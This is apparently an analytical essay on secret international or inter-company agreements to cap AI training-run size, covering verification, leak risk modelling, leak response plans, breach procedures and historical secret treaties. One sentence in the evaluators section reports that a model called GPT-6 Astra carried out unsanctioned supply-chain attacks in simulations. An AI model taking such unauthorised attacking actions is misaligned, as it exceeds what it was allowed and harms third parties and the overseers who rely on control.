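The nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models, disclosed some of the terms of its work with OpenAI in its August 2025 report on GPT-5. It had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report because METR had received sensitive information. METR said that no other report on its website had needed such approval.

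Government evaluators have different arrangements. Google DeepMind (2025) agreed to give the UK AI Security Institute access to proprietary models and data and to publish joint reports. A joint report normally needs both authors' consent, which gives the developer an informal veto. The institute also works voluntarily with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. It has still published unfavorable findings. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, attacking targets through the software or services they relied on.

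Anthropic has said it will admit outside evaluators, but the detailed terms don't appear to be public. A, B and C should set terms for their evaluator in their own agreement: "The evaluator may state publicly, without any party's approval, whether it received the access it requested. It may report a suspected breach to the custodians at any time. A party may ask it to remove security details from a publication, but the evaluator decides whether to remove them."

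### What would work now

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that companies can train a model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. One of their schemes combines special verification hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust.

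Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. They expect that operators could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could be put in place sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

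Scher and Thiergart likewise estimated in 2024 that most methods needed years of development. One promising exception was a secure processor attached to existing chips, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years. They were more hopeful about the near term because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can walk through a data centre and switch off machines need less cryptography, but the company has to trust them much more.

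If A, B and C signed a 12-month limit now, they couldn't wait for the better methods and would have to combine inventories, interviews, resident evaluators and ordinary logs. Three checks that each caught half of all breaches would together catch 87.5 percent if they failed independently, slightly more than the 84 percent detection rate that deterred cheating without publication in the earlier model. But the checks wouldn't be fully independent, because the same few managers could falsify a log and coach the engineers before their interviews.

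| Check | Who has to know the ceiling | What an outsider could infer | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Only the person who compares the totals with the limit | That the parties care about computing capacity, though export controls could also explain it | Now, with physical access |
| Power use | Nobody who reads the meters | When a site is busy | Meters exist, but they are weak evidence alone |
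| Logs and re-runs | Only the person who compares the totals with the limit | That the limit concerns training, if auditors re-run only training | Ordinary logs now; methods that resist a determined cheat need development |
| Confidential computing | Nobody outside the parties | The ceiling, if someone can submit enough test cases | Trials on small model tests, but not on training logs |
| Interviews | Whoever decides which answers to pursue | The subject of the limit, from the questions | Now |
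| Resident evaluators | An evaluator who may declare a breach | Little, if companies already admit evaluators for other reasons | Now, if the company allows it |

### Hiding the limit from the inspectors

Most of the people doing these checks don't need to know the ceiling. They can collect totals and pass them to one auditor who does, so fewer people could leak it. But their instructions may still reveal it. If inspectors are told to ignore every site with fewer than 30,000 chips, they can calculate that the parties are worried about runs of roughly 10^27 FLOP in a year.

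An enclave that outputs only yes or no can also reveal the ceiling. Someone who can submit invented logs could test the middle of the likely range and halve the range with each answer. Nine answers would identify the ceiling among the 450 possibilities in the earlier guessing example. The enclave should therefore accept only logs that all three companies have signed, and only once a month from each company. Even answers based on genuine logs reveal something. If outsiders know that A has just completed a run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP and the enclave reports that A is compliant, the ceiling must be at least that high.

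The parties could also try to hide the subject of the agreement by having inspectors ask about security, staffing and model tests when the agreement limits only training. This would disguise the limit but expose more of each company's secrets, and Coe and Vaynman blame such exposure for the failure of many negotiations. A, B and C would expose less by disclosing the subject. They already plan to announce that an agreement exists, and if they also announce that it concerns the size of training runs, their inspectors can ask direct questions and only the number has to stay hidden.

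This would be easier for two governments in one respect, because they could inspect each other using officials who already know the terms. Data centre staff would still see what those officials examined.

### When outsiders don't know the rule

Newspapers could help monitor the naval treaties of the 1920s because the limits were public, so a reporter who learned of an oversized battleship knew that it mattered. If the limit is secret, a journalist who discovers that A has started a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP might write only about the cost or the electricity bill. Outside reporting would still be useful, because B and C would read the article and recognise the breach. But outsiders are less likely to look for violations of a limit they don't know about, or to publish a fact that seems unimportant.

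As a hypothetical example, suppose the parties' own checks catch half of all breaches, and outsiders who know the rule would independently catch 30 percent. Together they would catch 65 percent. If secrecy cut the outsiders' rate to 10 percent, the total would fall to 55 percent. The loss would be greater if the parties' own checks were weaker or if B and C preferred to ignore A's breach.

One possible reply is to publish the rule and hide only the threshold. The US Internal Revenue Service does something similar. It uses a secret formula to help choose which returns to audit, but everyone knows they have to declare their income, so an employee can still report a dishonest employer. The comparison is imperfect because the formula affects only enforcement, whereas the ceiling is the obligation itself. An engineer at A who knew only that a limit existed couldn't tell whether a particular run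 broke it, but could report the run's size to an auditor who knew the number. This would preserve much of the help that employees can give, provided that the parties name the auditor publicly. It would help journalists less, because they still couldn't call anything a breach.

The parties could also publish a wider rule that covers the secret one. A public ceiling of 3 × 10^27 FLOP would let outsiders recognise the largest violations, but not a run of 2 × 10^27. A public duty to declare smaller runs would work better. A, B and C could promise to notify the auditor before starting any run above 10^26 FLOP. California law already imposes duties at that threshold, so using it would reveal little about the sealed ceiling.

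A company would then have to break the public rule to exceed the secret limit without the auditor's knowledge. An engineer who saw an undeclared run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP could report a breach of the public rule without knowing that the secret limit was twice as high. The remaining danger is that an auditor learns of a forbidden run and stays silent, which outsiders couldn't detect before publication.

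## How secrets leak and how to prepare for it

Every auditor or inspector who checks a sealed agreement is another person who could reveal it. Spies and courts have exposed confidential agreements early, and rivals have sometimes worked out a secret for themselves. A drafter should treat an early leak as likely and decide before signing how the parties will respond.

### How agreements become public

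Insiders are the most familiar source of leaks. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about PRISM, the agency's programme for collecting internet users' communications.

A new government may publish what it finds in its predecessor's files, as the Bolsheviks did about two weeks after they took power in Russia in 1917.

Spies can reveal an agreement before it is finished. Benno von Siebert, a secretary at the Russian embassy in London, copied its correspondence for Germany. In spring 1914 his copies showed that Britain and Russia were planning confidential naval talks, and German officials passed the story to a Berlin newspaper. When members of parliament asked about the talks, Foreign Secretary Sir Edward Grey gave an answer that was literally true but avoided the question. The German government knew from the copies that he was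 being evasive, and it trusted him less in the weeks before the war.

Lawsuits can expose confidential commercial terms. Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, and both companies wanted to keep the rate confidential. In November 2023, at the US government's antitrust trial against Google, an economist testifying for the company mentioned in open court that Apple received 36 percent of the revenue from those searches. A pacing agreement between A, B and C would be an obvious target for an antitrust lawsuit.

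Finally, a rival can infer a secret from what it sees. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Similarly, if A, B and C usually released a much larger model every year and then none of them did, D would suspect a limit, especially if satellite images showed new data centres idle. The companies could keep their spare chips busy by serving customers, but they couldn't easily hide the missing models.

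### The secret treaties of 1917

By 1917 the Allies had secretly promised each other large territorial gains. Russia would get Constantinople and the nearby straits, and Italy would get parts of Austria-Hungary, including much of the Dalmatian coast. Under the Sykes-Picot agreement of 1916, Britain and France planned to divide the Arab lands of the Ottoman Empire between them.

The Bolsheviks had promised in opposition to expose such deals. On 22 November 1917, Trotsky, the new commissar for foreign affairs, announced in *Publication of the Secret Treaties* that they would now do so. The first documents appeared the next day and pamphlets followed over the winter, according to Links' *Lenin and Trotsky on Wikileaks (well, sort of)*. The treaties caused an uproar in Britain and the United States when the Manchester Guardian printed them on 12 December. Cliff, in *The Peace of Brest-Litovsk*,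 part of a sympathetic biography, writes that Trotsky wanted to embarrass the Allies and encourage German workers to turn against their government, which had also made secret agreements.

Publication didn't cancel the treaties. Russia lost its share because the Bolsheviks gave up the claim and left the war. Britain and France still considered themselves bound by their promises to Italy. But President Woodrow Wilson, whose country had never signed the treaties, opposed the Italian claim to Dalmatia at the 1919 peace conference, and Italy received little of it. The leak wasn't the main reason for his opposition, because the British foreign secretary had sent him the texts months before the Bolsheviks published them.

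Ottoman leaders used the leaked text of the Sykes-Picot agreement to persuade Britain's Arab allies that Britain had deceived them. Sharif Hussein, who led the Arab revolt, asked the British for an explanation and received a vague reassurance. The revolt continued, and after the war Britain and France divided the region along somewhat different lines from those in the agreement. The two governments kept their bargain with each other, but the leak damaged the trust of allies who had fought without knowing about the agreement.

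### The leaks from the Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The main text was public, but some related documents were confidential.

#### Inspections at Parchin

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suspected that Iran had once tested explosives for a nuclear weapon at Parchin, a military site. On 19 August 2015 the Associated Press reported on a confidential arrangement for investigating this suspicion. Under the draft arrangement, Iranians would take the samples themselves while the IAEA monitored them remotely, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Parchin a Troubling Precedent for Inspections in Iran*.

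The Washington Examiner's *AP releases draft side deal between Iran and IAEA* (2015) reports that the AP removed some important details from its story, which led to heavy criticism of its reporting, and released the draft text the next day. Fox News' *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections at Parchin* reproduces the transcript and explains that the source let the reporters copy out the draft but not keep it. Two officials told the reporters that the draft matched the final version.

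Amano (2015) replied in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin* that the reports misrepresented the inspections. But he couldn't show how, because he was legally obliged to keep the arrangement confidential. The public had to choose between a detailed text and his general assurance. In September Amano confirmed that Iranians had taken the samples, under the agency's monitoring.

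The leak came while Congress was reviewing the deal. According to the *Legislative Bulletin* (2015) for the House resolution, opponents argued that President Obama had not sent Congress the agreements between Iran and the agency, so the 60-day review had never started and he couldn't lift sanctions. The House passed the resolution 245 to 186, Israel National News reports, but the Senate failed to block the deal and it took effect in January 2016.

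#### The enrichment plan

In July 2016 a diplomat gave the Associated Press Iran's long-term plan for enriching uranium, and a second diplomat confirmed it was authentic. CBS News' *AP: Confidential document eases Iran nuke constraints* reports that from January 2027, Iran could begin replacing its 5,060 old centrifuges with 2,500 to 3,500 better ones, which would more than double its rate of enrichment. The reporters calculated that the time Iran needed to make enough uranium for a bomb could fall from a year to six months or less. A US official replied that a cap on Iran's uranium stockpile would prevent such a sudden drop.

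Two weeks later, *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), a report by the Institute for Science and International Security, published most of the wording and estimated that the time would fall to four months by the plan's final year. The Institute points out that the plan had already gone to the IAEA, the six powers and Congress, and that its wording was no more sensitive than the public part of the deal. It believes the governments withheld the plan because Iran insisted.

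The two sides then argued about whether the plan had been secret. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Is There a New Secret Side Deal With Iran?* (2016) notes that the public deal mentioned the plan, and that the Associated Press later dropped the word "secret" from its story. In the terms used earlier, the plan was a shallow secret, because its existence was public but most people did not know its contents.

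Iran's response was mixed. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its nuclear agency, warned that Iran would regard it as a breach of commitments if the other side announced the plan, according to Tasnim News Agency's *Iran to Protest Leakage of Data on Long-Term Nuclear Program*. *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security* (Davenport, 2016) reports that Iran asked the IAEA to review how it protected documents, and that the IAEA denied leaking anything. But Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif called the plan a "matter of pride", as quoted in Ynet's *Iran's FM extolls country's ability to restore nuke program*. The leak helped him at home because it showed how much Iran had kept.

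#### Suspicion and a late correction

The Associated Press had wrongly described the plan as the only unpublished text linked to the Iran nuclear deal. In September 2016 the Institute reported that the parties had secretly exempted Iran from some limits so that the deal could start on time. Its sources were unnamed officials, and Reuters could not verify their account (*US, others agreed secret exemptions for Iran*, 2016). The Wisconsin Project considered the reported exemptions minor but worried that the same private committee could later approve serious ones (*The Real Problem with Iran's Nuclear Exemptions Is Secrecy*).

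In December the parties published eight restricted documents through the IAEA, with the agency's cover note, *Communication dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016). Global News' *Iran nuclear deal documents released by world powers* reports that officials said the release was meant to show unity against critics. It came nearly four months after the report on the exemptions, and after Americans had elected a president who opposed the deal.

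No party left the Iran nuclear deal because of a leak. When President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, one of his complaints was that the deal's limits would expire, and the leaked plan had drawn more attention to this. But most of the expiry dates had been public from the start, and he had opposed the deal before reporters obtained the plan. Still, the leaks probably made the deal harder to defend.

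### Estimating the chance of a leak

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a chance *p* of leaking it in a year. The chance that one person stays silent all year is 1 − *p*. If *N* people act independently for *t* years, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*)

A realistic value for *p* is hard to find. Grimes (2016) estimated it in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* from three American scandals that insiders exposed. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

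| Case | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which denied Black men treatment for syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 in 10,000 |

Grimes wanted to test conspiracy claims, such as that NASA faked the moon landings, a hoax that would have involved up to 411,000 employees. He calculates that a group has to stay below about 1,257 people to keep its risk of a leak under 5 percent for ten years. At his lowest estimate of the leak rate, a group of 1,000 would have about a 2 percent chance of a leak in five years.

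His own formula is slightly different:

*L* = 1 − *e*^(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Here *L* is the chance of exposure by year *t*. The two formulas give almost the same answer when leaks are rare, but his gives a lower one when leaks are common, because *φ* can never exceed 1. For a single year, his formula can't give more than 63 percent, however many people know the secret.

#### Criticism of the estimate

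Grimes also modelled groups that shrink as members die, and his graphs showed the total chance of exposure eventually falling. This is impossible, since an exposed secret can't become secret again. nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, that Grimes had applied a formula for constant risk to a risk that changes over time. Grimes (2016) fixed the formula in *Correction*, and his results for groups of constant size didn't change.

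The data are a bigger problem. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that three cases are too few, that none of the groups was small and that the numbers of people involved are guesses. The PRISM figure, for example, is the agency's entire staff. All three secrets came out, so the sample leaves out any secret that was kept. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that some types of conspiracy don't tend to fail.

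Counting people who didn't know the secret makes *p* too low, while leaving out secrets that survived makes it too high. Grimes acknowledges both errors and thinks the overcounting matters more. Even so, his highest estimate is 60 times his lowest, so the formula is more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting a leak.

The chance of a leak also depends on what the leaker stands to gain or lose. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if leaving it carries little penalty and brings large rewards. A surveillance contractor who leaks risks prison, while an engineer who reveals a company's training limit usually risks losing their job and being sued.

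### Why AI companies may leak more

The table shows the chance of at least one leak over the 24 months of the worked example. The 1 percent in the last column is an assumption.

| People who know | *p* = 4.09 in a million | *p* = 2.45 in 10,000 | *p* = 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.04% | 2.4% | 63% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 14% | 99.8% |

For a rough comparison, the Iranian plan had existed in some form for about a year when it leaked. If 500 people had seen it, which is a guess, a *p* of 0.14 percent would have made a leak as likely as not. That is about 340 times Grimes's lowest estimate.

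AI companies should have a higher *p* because their engineers can easily find other jobs, many of those engineers have strong views about safety, and reporters follow the industry closely. People briefed on the unpublished US framework soon described its main contents to journalists. OpenAI's exit agreements show that even a severe penalty may not prevent a leak.

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a confidential agreement that prohibited them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Willison (2024) quotes her report that anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his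 family's wealth.

Chief executive Sam Altman apologised the next day, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Four days later Vox published internal documents. One was a termination letter, signed by another executive, which required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity, according to an extract posted by mhlakhani (2024). Business Insider reports that in April 2023 Altman himself signed incorporation papers for the company that managed the equity, and that these papers contained similar powers. His signature made the apology much less convincing, though it doesn't prove that he had read those passages.

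OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the ban on criticism. In July, whistleblowers asked US securities regulators to investigate whether the company's agreements had illegally discouraged reports to the government. The secret terms failed to prevent criticism and became a scandal themselves. But they probably kept some people quiet for a year or more, so *p* may stay low for a while even at an AI company.

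### Limiting who knows

More compliance staff means more possible leakers. Suppose 30 people at A, B and C know the ceiling, and the companies add 20 inspectors, lawyers and engineers who know it too. At a *p* of 1 percent, the chance of a leak over two years rises from 45 to 63 percent. Over the 12 months when the ceiling is in force and a leak matters most, it rises from 26 to 39 percent. Although a leaked ceiling helps D, the added risk may be worth taking if the extra staff make cheating much harder, because an undetected breach defeats the purpose of the agreement.

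The companies can reduce the risk by limiting what each person knows. If 300 people work under the agreement but only 12 know the ceiling, the chance that someone leaks it within two years falls from 99.8 to 21 percent. One way to do this, described earlier, is to send the inspectors' totals to a single auditor. Each company could also give its planners an internal maximum a little below the ceiling, such as 8 × 10^26 FLOP, so that a planner who leaked that number wouldn't reveal the agreed one.

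Dividing knowledge means that fewer employees can recognise a breach, and several people who each know a part may together reveal the whole. It also does little against a spy whose job gives access to sensitive documents. Siebert held a junior post but saw the embassy's most important correspondence.

The formula assumes that people leak independently, which is also doubtful, because a round of layoffs or a safety scandal could make everyone at a company more willing to talk. It also leaves out the possibility that D could infer the secret by noticing a missing model.

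### Whether a publication date reduces leaks

Someone who would leak because they believe the public has a right to know may be willing to wait if publication is certain and reasonably soon. If a known publication date halved *p*, each person's annual chance of leaking, from 1 to 0.5 percent (the halving is a guess), the chance that at least one of 50 people leaks within two years would fall from 63 to 39 percent.

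Someone who wants to change the outcome has much less reason to wait for the publication date. The US Supreme Court normally publishes its decisions by early July, but in May 2022 the news site Politico published a draft of the ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion. The Court issued the decision less than eight weeks later. Its investigators found that 82 employees, besides the justices, had had access to the draft, but they couldn't identify the leaker or the motive. Drafts can still change, so the leaker may have wanted to influence the vote. The Parchin leak also came when it could do the most damage, with Congress about to vote.

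Drafts of most Supreme Court decisions never leak, so the example suggests only that a set publication date works less well for bitter disputes than for routine matters. An engineer who thinks that 10^27 FLOP is dangerously high would want to warn people during the 12 months when the companies can still lower the ceiling, because publication in month 24 would come a year too late.

### A leak plan

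A, B and C should agree on a plan for leaks before signing and name one person at each company who can carry it out within hours.

#### The public statement

The companies need a statement that will still be true if the full text comes out the next day. Grey's evasive answer and Altman's apology both did more damage because other people had the documents. Since the companies will already have announced the agreement and its subject, they could say: "We have agreed to limit the size of our training runs. The text is sealed and we will publish it on the announced date. We do not confirm or deny reports about its terms."

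The parties to a confidential agreement have to decline to confirm or deny false reports about it as well as true ones. If they denied every false report, their silence about a true one would confirm it.

#### Whether the duties continue

The Kennedy administration told the Soviet Union that revealing the Jupiter promise would cancel it. That rule made sense when only a few people knew and the Soviets had the most to gain from disclosure. With hundreds of people involved, the same rule would let any party escape the limit by leaking the text anonymously, and it would let an outsider destroy the agreement by stealing and publishing a copy.

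A better clause would read, "If anyone discloses a term of this agreement, the limit remains in force and the parties keep the other terms secret. Any party may call a meeting within 14 days to propose changes." The meeting matters because D might respond to a leaked limit by planning a larger run, and the companies may then want to change their limit together.

#### Releasing the true text

Sometimes companies do more harm by staying silent than by publishing part or all of their agreement. If a newspaper reported that A, B and C had agreed on prices as well as training runs, a refusal to comment would look like an admission. The companies could combine their key shares and publish the relevant clauses with proof that they match the original commitment. To disprove a rumour about a term that didn't exist, they would have to publish the whole text.

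Amano couldn't do this because he had no permission to publish the Parchin arrangement. The parties to an AI agreement should give that permission in advance: "If a public report seriously misstates this agreement, any party may ask the key holders to release as much of the text as is needed to correct the report. The key holders must decide within seven days." The deadline would prevent a delay like the one over the Iran documents.

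#### Protecting lawful whistleblowers

After a leak, companies usually try to find the source. Searching employees' messages could also expose someone who lawfully reported a danger to a regulator. The parties should have an outside lawyer run the investigation and limit it to unauthorised publication. The lawyer should not give any of the three companies the names of lawful whistleblowers.

The companies should also be able to defend the penalties in public. They could add to the reporting clause proposed earlier: "No party may take away a person's earned pay or equity because that person refuses to sign a confidentiality agreement or makes a lawful report. Everyone may disclose that they have a duty of confidentiality under this agreement." Employees who can safely report a breach to the auditor or a regulator have less reason to give the whole text to a newspaper.

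## Dealing with a breach or a change of leadership

A breach or a new leader can end an agreement while it is still secret. The parties can't take a dispute to a public court without revealing the agreement, so they have to decide before signing who will judge an accusation of breach and who will take over each leader's promises.

### From suspicion to response

Suppose that in month 5, satellite images and electricity data lead A to suspect that B has started a run above the ceiling. If the chance that B was cheating was 10 percent beforehand, and such data raised an alarm for 80 percent of cheating companies and 10 percent of honest ones, an alarm would be correct only 47 percent of the time. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the chance that B was cheating would be 88 percent. A should therefore begin by asking B about the data, because a false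 accusation could lead B to abandon a limit it was obeying.

A should send the question in writing and give the auditor a dated copy. A can protect its sources, but it has to name the site and dates so that B can answer. The main danger at this stage is delay, as American officials found when they challenged Israel over its nuclear programme in 1969.

Israel had pledged not to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. On 29 July two senior American officials asked its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what the pledge meant, whether Israel would sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and what it planned to do about missiles. *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (National Security Archive, 2006) shows that Rabin, who blamed the delay on an approaching election, gave his formal answers on 7 October, 70 days later. In that time, a developer with the 100,000 chips assumed earlier could complete about 60 percent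 of a 10^27 FLOP training run.

An American team visited the Dimona nuclear site that year, but this didn't settle the matter because the Israelis restricted the visit so tightly that the team could not make a "full examination". Some of its members also believed that their government wasn't prepared to support a real inspection. A, B and C can reduce this problem by letting the auditor choose the site and the method. If B refuses because it fears for its secrets, the auditor should offer a narrower check before counting the refusal against it.

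When a breach is found, all the parties may prefer to keep it quiet. In September 1969 the State Department told President Nixon that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb". Rabin then answered that Israel would not become a nuclear power, and national security adviser Henry Kissinger argued that this assurance gave the administration a "rationale for standing down". A public finding would probably have embarrassed Israel for building the bomb and the United States for failing to prevent it. Similarly, A and C might keep quiet about a breach by B because exposing it could bring lawsuits against all three.

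B shouldn't vote on its own case, and A and C are its competitors, so an outside panel of three people, named at signing, should decide by majority. The problem is harder with two governments, because requiring both to vote for a finding gives the accused a veto. A public procedure from the Vietnam War nearly had this flaw. In 1973, 12 governments endorsed the Paris peace agreement in an act reproduced in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Indochina*. They could reconvene to discuss violations if the United States and North Vietnam asked jointly, or if any six of the 12 did. Six were communist, so if North Vietnam and its allies objected, all six of the others had to agree. When North Vietnam was overrunning the South in April 1975, the Ford administration sent diplomatic notes to the members instead.

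The companies could agree on this clause: "A party must answer a written challenge within 5 days. The auditor must inspect within 10 more days, and the panel must decide within another 10. Only the panel may close a case. The custodians must keep its finding and publish it with this agreement." The procedure takes up to 25 days, in which B could complete about 22 percent of a run at the ceiling. A and C couldn't keep the breach secret permanently.

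### Means of enforcement

| Response | Works best when | Main weakness | Would it reveal the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one's own duties | The others can catch up quickly | It removes the limit from everyone | Probably, once larger models appear |
| Private arbitration | The parties disagree about the wording or the money owed | It is usually too slow to stop a training run | Only if the winner has to go to court |
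| Withdraw chips or market access | A government controls something the cheater needs | Chips already installed keep working | Often, because suppliers and investors will ask why |
| Forfeit a deposit | A custodian already holds enough money | A rich cheater may treat it as a fee | Not unless it appears in the accounts |
| Publish the breach | The cheater depends on public trust | The parties can use it only once | Yes |

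#### Suspension

International law lets a state suspend a treaty if the other side commits a serious breach. But if A and C respond to a breach by B by abandoning the ceiling completely, they lose the restraint they wanted. They could instead agree on a limited release: "If the panel finds that a party has started a run above the ceiling, the others may start runs of up to the same size." B would then gain less of a lead, and there would still be a limit on the size of A's and C's runs.

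#### Arbitration

Companies often settle disputes before private arbitrators they choose. An ordinary case can take more than a year, but the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce provide for an emergency arbitrator, who normally has 15 days to issue an order. If B ignored the order, A would have to ask a court to enforce it, and the dispute would probably become public. The court might also refuse if the pause broke competition law. In 1999 the European Court of Justice held that national courts that can annul awards on grounds of public policy must annul any award that conflicts with Article 101, the European ban on anticompetitive agreements.

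For two governments, arbitration may be the only legal route while the treaty is secret, because they can't invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN organ. The parties to any such agreement should fix the payment for a breach in advance, since arbitrators would struggle to calculate how much one party lost because the other trained a larger model.

#### Chips and market access

The June 2026 export-control directive against Anthropic shows how quickly a government can restrict a company. Companies have much less freedom to restrict each other. If A and C agreed to stop a chipmaker from supplying B, they might be organising an illegal boycott. A government that cut off a foreign rival would have to expect retaliation. China, for example, restricted exports of rare-earth metals in April 2025 after the United States raised tariffs.

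#### Publication

Exposing a breach would do the most damage to a developer that sells its models as the safe choice, because customers would learn that it had broken a safety promise. A developer whose customers mainly want the most capable model might lose little, and could use the publicity to advertise the size of its training run. A government that controls its press can keep the news from many of its citizens, but not from other governments. It would suffer mainly if those governments trusted it less.

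A party could also use the threat to publish as blackmail. If A could prove that B had cheated, A could demand a cheap licence in return for silence, and B could continue the forbidden run. The split key described earlier makes this harder, because A can't release an authenticated text on its own. The agreement should include this clause: "No party may request or accept anything in return for not reporting a breach."

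Publishing the whole text would also punish A and C, who kept their promise. The panel could instead release its finding and the clause that B broke, and leave the other clauses sealed until month 24.

### A public promise: the White House Accord

Outsiders can hold a company to a public promise without asking its partners or a custodian. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 shows how useful this is, even when the promise is voluntary.

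Each signatory agreed to four layers of control: the internal controls and outside auditors described earlier, an internal team to check that the controls work, and an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company could choose its own.

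On 3 December the companies and administration officials set the dates mentioned earlier for the auditors and board committees. CNA (2026) lists the other milestones from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, the deadline for hiring an auditor, each company is also to form its internal team. The companies are to announce a process for putting the internal controls into practice.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls.

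These dates let a journalist ask on 1 January whether a company has hired its auditor. They help much less in judging the audit, because nobody has published a standard for it. The reported terms also include no procedure for deciding whether a company has breached them. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

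#### Why consumer law might apply

The FTC can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means it could affect what the consumer buys or does. The accord's signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If a company then hired no auditor but continued to present itself as a signatory, the FTC could argue that it had misled its customers.

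*Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, an essay that predates the accord, makes this argument about earlier AI pledges. It notes that the FTC judges the overall message an ordinary consumer would take away, so vague wording doesn't necessarily protect a company. The FTC has used this approach in hundreds of privacy-policy cases, though the essay concedes that most ended in settlements, which leave the legal theory less tested. According to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, the agency has also told companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". That warning mainly concerned customer data, and a promise about board committees may matter less to someone choosing a chatbot.

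The FTC must also choose to bring the case. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* reports that the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that the United States should use its existing legal tools on AI, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. A successful first case would usually end with an order to stop the deception, and the FTC could seek fines only if the company broke it.

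#### Why it would not reach a secret promise

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, stressed in a comment to the FTC that liability ordinarily requires a representation, omission or promise likely to mislead consumers. If nobody outside A, B and C has heard of the ceiling, no customer has relied on it, and breaking it misleads only the other two companies. As with investors, A could still be liable for a false public statement, such as telling customers that it had made no agreement to limit its training. This would be true whether or not A had obeyed the ceiling.

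An agreement that is announced but whose text is sealed falls between these cases. If A, B and C say publicly that they have agreed to limit the size of their training runs, customers may choose them for that reason, and a company that secretly exceeds the limit may have deceived those customers. The FTC could demand the text in an investigation, but it would need a reason to investigate, and before month 24 that reason would probably have to come from a party, an employee or the auditor.

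### Secret promises under new leaders

#### Nixon's assurances to Thieu

In late 1972 President Nixon wanted South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, to accept a peace agreement that left North Vietnamese troops in the South. He threatened to settle without Thieu and privately promised to protect him afterwards. In a letter of 14 November, included in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vietnam*, Nixon gave Thieu his "absolute assurance" that he intended to take "swift and severe retaliatory action" if North Vietnam broke the agreement. In *Letter from Richard Nixon to Nguyen Van Thieu* (1973), written on 5 January, he promised to "respond with full force".

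The parties signed in Paris on 27 January 1973. That summer Congress, which hadn't seen the letters, prohibited spending on American combat in Indochina after 15 August. Nixon resigned a year later. In January 1975 President Ford told Congress that North Vietnam had close to 289,000 troops in the South and had captured a whole province. He asked for another $300 million in military aid. American forces didn't retaliate, and Saigon fell on 30 April.

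That month Senator Henry Jackson accused the administration of hiding secret agreements with South Vietnam, and wondered when Ford had learned of them all. Time's *Seeking the Last Exit from Viet Nam* reports that Jackson didn't know exactly what Nixon had promised. The White House conceded that private letters existed but said that Nixon had made the same commitments publicly. This was partly true. After a meeting in April 1973, Nixon and Thieu announced that threats to the agreement would call for vigorous reactions. The private letters made it much clearer that Nixon meant military force.

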